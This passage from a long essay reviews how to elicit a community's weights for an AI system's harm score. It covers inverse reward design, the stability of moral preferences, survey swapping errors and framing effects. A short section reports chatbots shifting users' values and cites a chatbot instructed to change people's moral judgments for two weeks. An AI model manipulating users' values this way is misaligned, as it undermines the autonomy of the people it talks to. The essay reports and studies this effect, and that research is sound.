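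Researchers also use inverse reinforcement learning to examine AI systems. *The Alignment Auditor* infers a distribution over a language model's objectives, narrows it with successive rounds of evidence, and identifies prompts on which the inferred objective is unreliable. This method estimates the model's objectives, not a community's weights, which would have to come from the community.

### From one designer to a community

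Inverse reward design models one designer with one set of true weights, so applying it to a community is an extension. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) supplies part of what that extension would need, a way to combine separately stated weights. A person states weights for each environment, and the method multiplies the likelihoods of these statements to find weights that explain them all. In user studies, participants tried both this approach and choosing a single set of weights to suit every environment. Stating separate weights took 51.4 percent less time on average, and the shortfall from the best possible performance was 69.8 percent smaller. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. This suggests that a community should consider small cases with a few harms each instead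 of setting all its weights at once.

However, the researchers had shown participants the behaviour they were supposed to produce. The study tested how well people could communicate a known goal, whereas a community also has to work out its goal.

Multiplying likelihoods also goes wrong when people want different things. Suppose 50 community members state a headache weight of 0.25 and 50 state 4, and all of them are right about their own values. With the figures in the table, the combined evidence favours 0.25 over 1 by about 35 million to one and practically rules out 4, so the analyst would be almost certain of a weight that half the community rejects.

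Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, study this kind of conflict between two stated or inferred rewards. They simulate behaviour that follows one reward some of the time and the other the rest, and infer a reward from each mixture. Judged by the true reward, acting on any reward inferred this way is never worse than acting on the worse of the two originals. In a simulated kitchen where one reward favoured cake and the other toast, the ideal was to make dough, which both need, and then stop. Their method usually did this, but sometimes did nothing.

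For a safety policy, the equivalent would be to take the steps that both sides accept and wait for a decision on the rest. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume that there is one true reward and that at least one source is mistaken about it. A community may have no common set of weights. Inferring a separate distribution for each member would distinguish uncertainty from disagreement, because asking someone more questions can narrow their distribution but can't remove a difference in values between members.

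### Whether the assumptions hold

The formula assumes that people choose weights by observing the behavior they produce, as Alice does when she adjusts her reward function until the robot behaves well. Most survey respondents never see a system act on their answers, so there is little reason to expect those answers to produce good decisions even in familiar cases. To justify the assumption, a community would have to see which requests the assistant answers under each setting and be able to change the weights in response. The analyst would also need a record of the cases the community looked at, because without it the analyst can't use the method to identify which weights are untested.

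Another assumption is that the analyst knows β. In the health assistant example, a β of 0.2 gave a headache weight of 1 a posterior probability of 64 percent. With a β of 2, the probability would be over 99.9 percent. With a β of 0.02, it would be 33 percent, and the analyst would have learned almost nothing from the community's answer. The analyst can't tell from a single statement which value is right. β may also change as people learn, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling people's mistakes assumed that the way they choose stays fixed.

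The list of features also has to contain the information that matters. The analyst could be uncertain about the weight of hospital stays only because the system counted them. Without that feature, the cautious assistant would have treated the new request as harmless. The robot in the harder version of Lavaland had no indicator for lava, but its 50 measurements differed between lava and the other terrains. By contrast, SafetyAnalyst's tree for the post about feeding honey to infants contained nothing about the physical harm.

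### Values and mistakes

All these methods have to separate what people value from the mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to do this. They model a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's biases. Any reward function can produce any behaviour if it is paired with the right planner.

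A respondent who always chooses to save a child over any amount of cash may value the child more and choose accordingly, may value the cash more and always pick the option they like less, or may value neither and choose out of habit. All three explanations fit the choices perfectly, so observing more choices doesn't help to tell them apart.

Scientists usually choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, because the explanation from habit is about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both the person's values and their way of choosing also adds almost nothing to the length of the description, so we cannot use simplicity to tell a reward function from its exact opposite.

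Two points weaken Armstrong and Mindermann's case against simplicity but don't defeat it. One objection is that the same argument would count against preferring simple theories in physics, where that preference works well, since someone could also describe the universe with "laws" that merely list every event. Armstrong and Mindermann also give only informal reasons for thinking that the sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, and they call this claim a conjecture. But a physical theory can succeed just by predicting events, whereas a harm score needs people's values separated from their errors. The problem of opposites also remains even if the sensible account is the simplest, because its mirror image is nearly as simple.

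Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they err. A survey designer can safely assume that people don't systematically choose the opposite of what they want, but smaller biases are harder to rule out. If people exaggerate vivid harms whenever they state weights, an analyst using inverse reward design will treat the exaggeration as part of their values, because the formula allows only for random mistakes. Asking more people would then make the analyst more confident in the wrong weights.

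Later work has examined how much such errors matter. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that the standard models of human choice are wrong in most applications, and describes two remedies, adding known biases to the model by hand and learning from data how people err. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies exactly which errors several common models can tolerate. It also concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate the ambiguity except perhaps in very narrow domains. A score for a few harms in a fixed set of cases might be narrow enough, but a general safety policy would not.

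### Asking about the neglected harm

An analyst who knows which weights are uncertain can ask about them. In an example from *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), Alice sets up an assistant to buy flights and forgets to penalise overnight ones. The assistant offers her two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and another that would buy an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, which shows that avoiding the overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her. In simulations, even randomly chosen small questions like this led to better decisions than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. The simulated user made mistakes exactly as the method assumed, so real people may need more questions.

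In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) apply the same idea to robots that learn from demonstrations. Their method identifies features that the teacher neglected, discards what the demonstrations seemed to show about those features, and chooses questions to learn about them instead. After five questions in simulation, it did 13 percent better on average than a standard method that kept the misleading evidence. It also improved learning in a study with 12 people, and so did telling them which feature the robot was unsure about. As in the study by Ratner and colleagues, the participants knew the goal in advance.

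In the simulations, when people attended only to the neglected feature, performance rose over the first few questions but then fell if only one feature had been neglected. Their answers showed how they felt about that feature but not how to balance it against the others. One participant in the user study was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the feature the robot had named. Asking a community whether fewer hospital stays are better would therefore be useless for setting the health assistant's weights. The community has to say whether it would accept one hospital stay to help 400 people, to help 50, and to help 2,000.

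## How stable the answers are when people are asked again

A community member could say on Monday that a health assistant is allowed to put one person in hospital to help 400 others, and on Thursday that it isn't, without having changed their weights. If they firmly hold that one hospital stay is as bad as 400 days of headache, they will always call the stay worse than 50 days of headache, but they may answer either way at 390 or 410. Their weight can also change without affecting an answer. If it drops from 400 to 250, they will still call the stay worse than 50 days of headache.

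A community's average weights can stay about the same even when its members change their answers, as long as the changes offset each other. A system's decisions can also stay the same when the community's weights change, as long as few scores were close to the threshold. A designer therefore has to separately check the stability of single answers, one person's fitted weights, the group's weights, and the resulting decisions.

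### Single answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and invited them to up to ten sessions of 60 comparisons each over two weeks. Every session included the same six comparisons. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the side on which each patient appeared, to make the repeats harder to recognise. Only 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second answered enough questions to be included in the results, and they were probably more conscientious than the people who dropped out.

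Boerstler and colleagues measured response stability, the share of repetitions of one question on which a person gives their most frequent answer. Someone who picks Patient A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 80 percent. In the larger study, stability averaged 99 percent or more on the three easy comparisons and 86 to 88 percent on the three controversial ones. In summarising both studies, they say people changed their answers to controversial comparisons about 10 to 18 percent of the time, but the figures they list for the comparisons that actually divided people range from 10 to 14 percent.

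The averages don't show how much stability varied from person to person. On each controversial comparison in the larger study, between 15 and 23 of the 52 participants never changed their answer, while three or four split their answers almost evenly between the two options. Only five participants were consistent on all six comparisons.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people change their answers. After each choice in the larger study, participants saw a window where they could confirm it or go back, and on the repeated comparisons they went back less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. On one controversial comparison, they took 13.7 seconds on average to do so, compared with 9.1 seconds to give the usual answer. Answers were least stable when a person's own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, which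 is also when someone with fixed weights would waver.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with eight features per patient. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart on average. Each session included the six repeated comparisons twice. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

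A stability of 80 percent is less than halfway from coin-tossing to perfect consistency. Stability is measured as the share of repetitions on which a person gave their more frequent answer, so someone who tossed a coin for each of six repetitions would still score 66 percent on average.

### One person's weights

To find out whether the weights behind the answers change, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers in each session. They then compared the models' predictions for 10,000 randomly generated pairs of patients. Their measure, model stability, removes the agreement that would arise by chance:

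model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80 percent of pairs and chance would produce 50 percent, model stability is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Boerstler and colleagues had earlier reported only the raw agreement, which can be converted the same way if chance agreement is 50 percent. The table gives the results from their larger study.

| Models compared | Raw agreement | Model stability |
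|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of one simulated person who follows a fixed rule | 88.6% | 0.77 |
| Two sessions of one real person | 79.6% | 0.59 |
| Two different people | 73.4% | 0.47 |

The simulated person in the first row is perfectly consistent, so the missing 11 points come entirely from the difficulty of fitting a model to 60 answers. Real people fall another nine points short. Boerstler and colleagues take this gap as evidence that participants changed how they decided between sessions, but people with constant weights who sometimes made mistakes would also fall short. Separating the two explanations would require a simulated person who makes random mistakes at the rate seen in the repeated comparisons.

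People agreed with themselves only six points more than they agreed with strangers, but this comparison somewhat understates their consistency. The researchers compared different people using models fitted to all of each person's sessions, but compared each person with themselves using models fitted to single sessions. The single-session models had far less data, which lowers their agreement with one another.

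Keswani and colleagues found that models from sessions further apart agreed less, as they would if weights drifted steadily, but the correlation between model stability and the time between sessions was only −0.12. Elapsed time therefore accounts for very little of the disagreement, at least over the roughly week-long study.

The researchers also sorted participants into four groups, splitting them at the median on each kind of stability.

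| Answers | Fitted models | People | What they did over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and increasingly on one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then narrowed down |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their importance |

A split at the median makes about half the sample "unstable" by definition, so the group sizes don't show how common instability is. The measure of model stability adds up the agreement between successive sessions, so someone who completed five sessions has four terms in the sum, while someone who completed three has only two. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, the split partly sorts people by how many sessions they finished. Their evidence that the last group kept changing its weights has a similar weakness,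 because it is a running total of changes, which can only rise.

The narrowing in the first two groups could mean that people got tired and took a shortcut, or that they worked out what they cared about. A designer would want their early answers if they were tired and their late answers if they were learning. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone can't show which happened, and suggest asking people for their reasons. The two-day breaks are weak evidence against tiredness, since people came back rested, though they may have been just as bored.

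Stable answers may also be inaccurate. Participants who completed all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. People with the most stable answers gave ratings that matched their choices worst, apparently because they rated several features as important but used only a few. The result is only borderline significant, but it is a reason not to build a community's weights solely from its most consistent members.

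Instability also makes people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained three kinds of model to predict participants' choices, and the error rate was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For models fitted to each person separately, errors in the least stable group also mostly grew with the number of questions since training. Part of the gap between the groups would remain even if the models matched each person's true preferences exactly, because they would still mispredict any answer a person gave by mistake.

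### Noise and changes of mind

People also change their answers to moral dilemmas. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked participants to judge the same acts three times, 6 to 8 days apart. The acts came from sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can prevent one loss only by causing another, such as by diverting a runaway trolley from five people toward one. According to Imperfect Cognitions' *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), ratings in the first two rounds correlated at 0.66. Participants changed their rating at least slightly in 49 percent of cases, and in 14 percent they no longer held the judgment they had given a week earlier. If opinions did not change between the rounds, a correlation of 0.66 means that about a third of the variation in ratings was noise.

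Three rounds also allow a test of whether opinions stayed fixed. Suppose each rating is a settled opinion plus random noise. A rating that moves between the first two rounds should then, on average, move halfway back in the third, so plotting the second change against the first should give a slope of −0.5. If every change is a lasting change of mind, the slope should be about zero. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) analysed a study of the same design with 241 participants and found a slope of −0.39. On this simple account, noise produced nearly four-fifths of the variation in how far ratings moved.

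Rehren's other results also suggest that few people had reconsidered. Participants who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking changed their ratings no more than others. People who had switched sides between the first two rounds were much more likely to switch again. Only 6 percent switched sides on whether a surgeon should kill a healthy patient to save five others with the organs, while 20 percent did on whether to divert poisonous gas from five workers to one.

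Rehren compared these figures with data from a panel of 127 people who had rated general moral statements, such as the claim that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. Over two and a half years, they switched sides on 13 to 20 percent of the judgments, hardly more than the 14 percent for dilemmas after one week. The comparison is loose because the questions differed. But if moral opinions drifted steadily, people should have switched sides much more often over a period 130 times as long.

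Most of this instability therefore looks like noise rather than drift. A designer can average out noise by repeating the questions, but weights that drift would go out of date.

### Correcting for swapped answers

Clayton and colleagues measured noise in conjoint surveys by asking people the same question twice within minutes, too soon for almost anyone to have changed their mind. They reran eight published surveys with new respondents and, after the usual five choices, repeated the first one with the positions of the two options swapped. Agreement between the two answers ranged from 73 to 81 percent. None of the 9,472 people in their various surveys reported noticing a repeated question.

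Clayton and colleagues treat each disagreement as the result of a swapping error, a recorded choice that is the opposite of the one the respondent prefers. If τ is the probability of a swap, two answers agree when neither is swapped or when both are. The probability of agreement, A, is therefore

A = (1 − τ)² + τ²

and solving for τ gives

τ = [1 − √(2A − 1)] / 2

With agreement of 75 percent, τ is (1 − √0.5) / 2, or about 0.146, which means roughly one recorded choice in seven is wrong. The share of pairs that disagree is higher, at one in four, because either choice in a pair can be swapped. The same arithmetic connects these surveys to the kidney studies. A person who gives their usual answer 85 percent of the time will give the same answer on two occasions 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5 percent of the time, so a stability of 85 percent and an agreement of 75 percent can describe about the same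 amount of wavering.

Swaps don't cancel out, because they always pull a result toward an even split. Suppose a share s of respondents truly prefer the options with a certain attribute. The survey will record

s(1 − τ) + (1 − s)τ = τ + (1 − 2τ)s

An AMCE is the difference between two such shares. The first τ cancels in the subtraction, which leaves the true effect multiplied by 1 − 2τ. At 75 percent agreement, this factor is 0.707. Dividing the observed AMCE by the factor recovers the true effect, so an observed AMCE of 0.10 becomes 0.14.

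| Agreement between identical questions | Swapping error | Share of the true AMCE that the survey shows | Corrected value of an observed 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.03 | 95% | 0.11 |
| 81% | 0.11 | 79% | 0.13 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 71% | 0.14 |
| 73% | 0.16 | 68% | 0.15 |
| 60% | 0.28 | 45% | 0.22 |

The correction requires one extra question per respondent. It assumes that the errors in a person's two answers are independent, which may be optimistic. Someone who misreads an attribute the same way both times will give consistent but wrong answers, so the true error could be larger than the agreement between answers suggests.

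### Close calls and the ratio between harms

If the swapping error is the same for every attribute, it shrinks all AMCEs by the same factor and does not change their ratios. For example, true effects of 0.20 and 0.05 would be estimated as 0.141 and 0.035, and the first would still be four times the second. But if respondents swap 5 percent of their answers for the first attribute and 20 percent for the second, the estimates become 0.18 and 0.03, and the ratio rises to six.

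Clayton and colleagues searched thoroughly for such differences and found little evidence of them. In one test, respondents chose between news articles that varied only in headline and source, which allowed 48 pairs. How reliably people answered each pair was only weakly correlated across two separate samples (0.23, not significantly different from zero). However, with only about 50 answers per pair in one sample and 100 in the other, the test could easily have missed differences of several points.

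In all the kidney studies, people gave more stable answers to lopsided comparisons than to hard ones, which suggests that difficulty strongly affects stability. The two sets of results differ partly because Boerstler and colleagues built their easy comparisons so that nearly everyone would choose the same patient, while a conjoint survey draws its attributes at random and seldom produces anything so lopsided. When Clayton and colleagues made political candidates uniformly liberal or conservative, agreement a week later was 78 to 82 percent, compared with 66 to 73 percent for candidates with mixed positions. They consider uniform candidates too artificial to matter for surveys about elections. But in a survey about AI harms, a choice between a death and a refused answer would be both lopsided and realistic.

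Exchange rates depend on the kind of errors people make. The logit model already assumes that most errors occur on close calls. Clayton and colleagues advise against applying their correction if this assumption holds and people never swap answers at random. If people also swap answers at random, however severe the harm, the model's estimates will be too low for severe harms.

In the earlier example, a death has a coefficient of −4 and a refused answer −0.2, so a death is 20 times as bad. Without swaps, 98.2 percent of respondents avoid the death when nothing else differs, and 55.0 percent avoid the refusal. With a swapping error of 0.146, those shares appear to be 84.1 and 53.5 percent. Converting these into coefficients would give −1.66 and −0.14, which makes a death only about 12 times as bad. Correcting the shares first restores the ratio of 20.

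The 15 percent swapping rate may not apply to a community's answers about deaths, however. In the studies by Boerstler and colleagues, participants departed from their usual answer at most 1 percent of the time on the easy comparisons. If 1 percent is the true swapping error, the ratio in the example falls only from 20 to 18, and the rest of the wavering is consistent with the logit model. But in the study by Keswani and colleagues, people departed from their usual answer about 6 percent of the time even on the steadiest comparison. A swapping error of that size would lower the ratio to about 14. Clayton and colleagues reject the pure random-utility account partly because experiments have often found people breaking the rules of expected utility, but those violations don't explain why errors should be as common on easy questions as on hard ones.

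A survey designer can find out which account fits by repeating two questions, one lopsided and one difficult. If people give the same answer both times about 99 percent of the time on the lopsided question and 75 percent on the difficult one, the logit coefficients need little correction. If the rate is 75 percent on both, the weights on severe harms are far too low.

Boerstler and colleagues point out that difficult comparisons are the most informative about where a person's decision changes. If someone calls a hospital stay worse than 50 headaches, an analyst learns only that their exchange rate is above 50. To find out whether it is nearer 300 or 500, the analyst has to ask about numbers in that range, where the answers are least reliable. Asking each of these questions several times is expensive, but easier questions would yield stable answers that contain little information about the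 weight.

### Whether the noise cancels in a group

Averages over many people's answers are much steadier than individual answers, as Sullivan found in his experiment with the cats. Clayton and colleagues provide larger-scale evidence from eight repeated surveys containing 170 average marginal component effects (AMCEs). Within a typical survey, the new estimates correlated at 0.9 with the published ones, even though the respondents were different people and some of the original surveys were years old.

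The noise still makes estimates less precise. Near an even split, correcting for a swapping error of 0.146 doubles the variance of an estimated share, so 1,000 answers contain about as much information as 500 answers without errors. More respondents can make up for the lost precision, but they don't undo the shrinkage, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the shrunken effect.

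Noise can also bias a group's result if some members answer more erratically than others. Suppose half a community favours a setting, with a true effect of 0.20 and a swapping error of 0.05, and the other half opposes it equally strongly, with a swapping error of 0.20. The measured effects would be 0.18 and −0.12, which average 0.03, so the community would seem to lean in favour although it is evenly divided.

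This matters in practice because reliability differs between groups. Clayton and colleagues often found that younger, non-white and male respondents were less consistent when asked again, so an uncorrected average gives their views less influence. Inconsistent answers also distort comparisons between groups. When the researchers corrected 1,870 differences between subgroups' AMCEs, using a separate swapping error for each subgroup, about 82 percent of the differences grew, 12 percent shrank and 5 percent changed sign. In one survey, Republicans had seemed more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who worked as house cleaners, but after the correction Democrats were more opposed.

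In a close vote on one of Boerstler and colleagues' controversial comparisons, participants chose Patient A in 52.9 percent of cases. The researchers say that instability makes it hard to be certain that the group prefers this patient. But if supporters of both patients mistakenly swap their answers equally often, the swaps can pull a majority toward 50 percent without turning it into a minority. Correcting for a swapping error of 0.146 raises the figure to about 54 percent. The small sample is a greater reason for doubt, since only 52 people took part and the margin of error is up to 13 or 14 points.

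### When everyone moves together

Errors cancel in a group only if people err in different directions, so an event that affects everyone at once can move the average. Luyten and Kessels (2023), in *Stability of Stated Preferences*, happened to measure the effect of such an event. In December 2019 they asked people in Flanders, Belgium, to choose between vaccination programmes competing for public money. They repeated the survey in April 2020, during the first COVID-19 lockdown. After they excluded careless answers, 612 people had completed both rounds of ten choices.

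The programmes differed in how many deaths, lasting illnesses and temporary illnesses they would prevent. They also differed in whether the vaccine could eradicate the disease, how certain its effectiveness was, how much money it would save, and whether the disease mainly affected the poor. In both rounds people cared most about eradication and certainty, and the savings made no difference. Among the 612, only the importance of preventing deaths changed significantly, and it fell. This surprised the researchers, who speculate that daily death tolls in the news had made people less sensitive to deaths from infectious disease.

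Luyten and Kessels call the changes relatively small given how radically life had changed. That is fair for the ranking of the attributes, but the exchange rates between them moved more. The ratios of the published coefficients for the 612 show that preventing one death counted as much as preventing about 11 lasting illnesses in December, but only 7 in April. That is a drop of more than a third and roughly four times its standard error. The value of eradicating a disease rose from about 79 prevented deaths to about 131. A harm score uses these ratios, so a community that set its weights in December would have set quite different ones four months later.

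The study had no group that answered twice without a pandemic in between, so some of the shift could have come from repeating the survey. Luyten and Kessels cite many earlier choice experiments, mostly on environmental policy, in which results stayed similar over gaps of minutes to years. Repetition therefore probably explains little of the shift. It is unclear whether the weight on deaths recovered after the lockdown.

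Conversations with AI models could be another shared influence, since many people now talk to the same few systems. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 adults in the United States to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first spent up to ten minutes discussing the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed the models to help participants think without recommending anything or promoting any values. A control group read a fixed set of AI-written considerations and couldn't reply.

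Everyone then filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. Compared with the control group, people who had talked with any of the three models gave more priority to personal goals, especially their own success and influence, relative to concern for other people and social order. The shift was small to moderate, between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. It had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which participants handled without AI.

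The questionnaire measures broad values such as achievement and tradition, so the result doesn't show that anyone's exchange rate between two harms would change. It is still worrying that all three models moved people the same way, because a shared shift doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Organisers also couldn't detect the shift by asking participants what they thought of the model, because those opinions didn't predict who shifted. A community that lets people discuss a survey with a chatbot while they answer would do well to have a random half answer without one.

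Because the effect fades so quickly, a short delay between the conversation and the survey might remove it. A short delay may not be enough if the chatbot argues for a position. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments had effects that lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

### Whether the decisions change

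How much the change in the rate matters depends on the cases the system has to decide. Suppose the Flemish government could fund either a programme that prevents 10 deaths or one that prevents 90 lasting illnesses. At December's rate, 10 deaths count as much as 113 lasting illnesses, so the government would fund the first programme. At April's rate, they count as much as 72, so it would fund the second. If the second programme prevented only 50 lasting illnesses, the government would fund the first at either rate.

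In the fasting example, a hospital stay counted as much as 400 days of headache, and the decision changed only when the rate fell below 100. The same proportional fall as in Flanders would take the rate from 400 to about 256, and the system would still refuse to hand out the plan. If a community's rate started at 130, that fall would take it to 83, and the system would begin handing out the plan.

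Boerstler and colleagues suggest that asking people once may be enough where 80 to 90 percent stability is acceptable, but that decisions as serious as who gets a kidney need repeated questions. That is sensible, though the stability of the answers is only a rough guide to how stable the decisions are. A designer can measure the stability of the decisions directly by scoring a sample of real requests with the weights from each round and counting how many decisions change. The requests need to be real because randomly generated cases may include many more or many fewer close calls than occur in use.

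## Framing effects, and whether there is a weight to find

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by the wording, order or format of a question whose content stays the same. For example, more people accept an operation with "a 90 percent survival rate" than one with "a 10 percent mortality rate". Repeating a question in one format reveals random noise but not framing effects, because the format shifts every answer in the same direction. Several framing effects are large enough to double or halve a tradeoff weight.

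### Choosing, pricing and matching

People often contradict their own choices when they have to put a number on the same options. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with almost the same expected value. In a typical pair, one bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and the other a 33 percent chance of winning $16, with small losses otherwise. Many people chose the safer bet but later put a higher price on the riskier one, which psychologists call a preference reversal. Of 173 participants, 127 did this every time they had chosen the safer bet. A common explanation is that people pay more attention to the size of the prize when naming a price and to the odds when choosing.

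Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic (1988) found a similar conflict when people traded off casualties against money. One road safety programme would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, and another would leave 570 and cost $12 million. When people chose between them, 67 percent picked the expensive programme. Other people saw the same figures with one missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4 percent of their answers implied a preference for the expensive programme.

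The expensive programme costs $43 million more and prevents 70 more casualties, or about $614,000 per casualty. Two thirds of the people asked to choose between the programmes therefore valued a prevented casualty at more than $614,000, but almost none of those asked to fill in a number did. Discrete choice experiments ask people to choose, while person trade-offs ask them to fill in a number, so two communities with the same views could end up with very different weights on severe harms because their analysts used different methods.

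### The number harmed

A harm score multiplies each weight by the number of people harmed, so it needs a weight per person. But people who value a whole group often take little notice of its size. Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked how much people would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. Separate groups read that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds died each year, and they offered $80, $78 and $88 on average. That is 4 cents per bird in the smallest case and about 0.04 cents in the largest. IDinsight's respondents were a little more sensitive to size, but their payments only about doubled when the reduction in risk rose thirtyfold.

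An analyst who had asked only about 2,000 birds would not have known that the answer does not scale to 200,000. Every survey that feeds a harm score should therefore vary the number of victims widely enough to show whether the total value grows with it. If it doesn't, the analyst can't derive a weight per bird from the answers, because they value only "some birds."

### Weights that ignore the range

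A normalised weight should shrink when the gap between an attribute's best and worst levels shrinks. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied these gaps in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* and found that people adjusted their weights too little. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, compares such results on an index that is 1 for full adjustment and 0 for none. Von Nitzsch and Weber's results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. In Fischer's experiments, the index was 0.12 with direct ratings of importance, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 with questions about tradeoffs.

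This can reverse a decision. Suppose a community thinks one hospital stay is as bad as 50 days of headache. At that rate, the system in the fasting example gives out the plan. Members state their weights with up to ten hospital stays in mind, and keep those weights when the analyst lowers the maximum to two. The analyst then spreads the hospital weight over a fifth as many stays, so the implied rate rises to 250 headache days per stay and the system withholds the plan. Even if members moved a third of the way toward the correct weights, the rate would be about 180, and the system would still withhold it.

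Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggest that people may already have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance, and so see no reason to change their answer when the options are close together. On this explanation, they aren't being careless. Beattie and Baron (1991), whose work Monat reviews, found no adjustment to the range in five of six experiments. The exception used invented scales of leadership and interpersonal skill, which participants couldn't connect with anything they knew.

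On this view, people hold fairly steady weights, and the analyst misreads them. Monat gives the example of a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and compares three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the analyst stretches that $200 gap over the full scale, the cheapest car wins easily, even though it is no better in any other respect. Monat recommends a "global scale" instead, which runs from the worst level the person can imagine to the best and stays fixed whatever the options are. For a harm score, it is simpler to ask people to compare fixed amounts, such as one hospital stay against a number of headaches. Fischer's results suggest that this reduces the error but does not remove it.

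### Splitting a harm, and the numbers people reach for

The way an analyst divides up the harms also affects their weights. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives, which the researchers broke down into three, four, five or six attributes. Under several methods, objectives got significantly more weight when they were broken down in more detail. The effect was somewhat smaller for methods that infer weights from judgments of whole options.

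*On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) shows how large the effect can be. When people weighted two objectives, A and B, as wholes, the average weights were 0.53 and 0.47. When they weighted the two parts of A and the four parts of B separately, the totals were 0.36 and 0.64, which halved the ratio of A to B.

These averages are close to what equal shares would produce, which is 0.50 each for two wholes, and 0.33 and 0.67 for six parts. So we can learn very little from the averages about what participants valued, though individual answers can be more informative. One participant gave B a weight of 0.77 as a whole and 0.79 in parts, while others gave an objective less weight after the split. Pöyhönen warns that an average may not match anyone's opinion.

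If a community divided 100 points evenly among SafetyAnalyst's 16 categories of harmful action, deception would get about 6. If a designer replaced deception with four narrower categories and the community again divided the points evenly, those four would get about 21 in total, even though nobody had changed their mind about deception.

Warning people about the bias may not be enough to prevent it. *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008) tried instruction and training with local residents and students in a real case about regulating a lake and river. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) lists this study among those in which splitting still raised the weights. It also examined 61 real environmental and energy decisions and found that the structure of the list of objectives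 can substantially influence the weights. But it found no general tendency to weight everything equally, so some of the equal averages in experiments may come from people whose opposite priorities cancel out.

The numbers that a method suggests also affect the weights people give. One method tells people to give the least important attribute 10 points and work upward, and another tells them to give the most important 100 and work downward. Pöyhönen gives the example of a person who answers 10, 20, 40 and 70 under the first method, and 70, 80, 90 and 100 under the second. The most important attribute then has 7 times the weight of the least important under the first method, but only about 1.4 times under the second. Only the ranking is the same, and Pöyhönen suspects that such numbers express nothing more than a ranking.

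Verbal judgments are no safer than numerical ones. In one of Pöyhönen's experiments, people compared attributes in words, and the method converted "strongly more important" to a ratio of 5 on one scale and 2.33 on another. People used the phrase about equally often with both scales, in 22 and 18 percent of comparisons respectively. A designer who attaches numbers to labels like "minor" and "major" takes the same risk.

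### Leaving out an option

A forced choice can produce a weight for a trait that people do not want to weigh. Players of the Moral Machine had to choose which of two groups a self-driving car would kill, and could not tell it to ignore age, sex or status. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) added the option of treating people equally, and most respondents chose it. The wording of that option also mattered, because few people like to reject "equal treatment". When Bigman and Gray used less favourable wording in a second study, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

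Suppose 80 of 100 players want the car to ignore age but spare the young 60 percent of the time when they have to choose. The other 20 always spare the young. Together they spare the young in 68 percent of cases and the old in 32 percent. That 36-point gap looks like a strong public preference for the young, although four fifths of the players want age to have a weight of zero.

Bigman and Gray attribute the Moral Machine's unequal preferences to its format, but the two surveys seem to have measured different things. The Moral Machine measured which way people lean when they can't choose equality, while Bigman and Gray measured which policy people want. A designer writing a policy needs the second measurement, and should offer "neither should count for more" as an answer.

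### Ratings of harmful prompts

Framing also affects judgments about AI. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of these ratings may not express preferences at all. They searched two public datasets for people who had rated the same or very similar content more than once.

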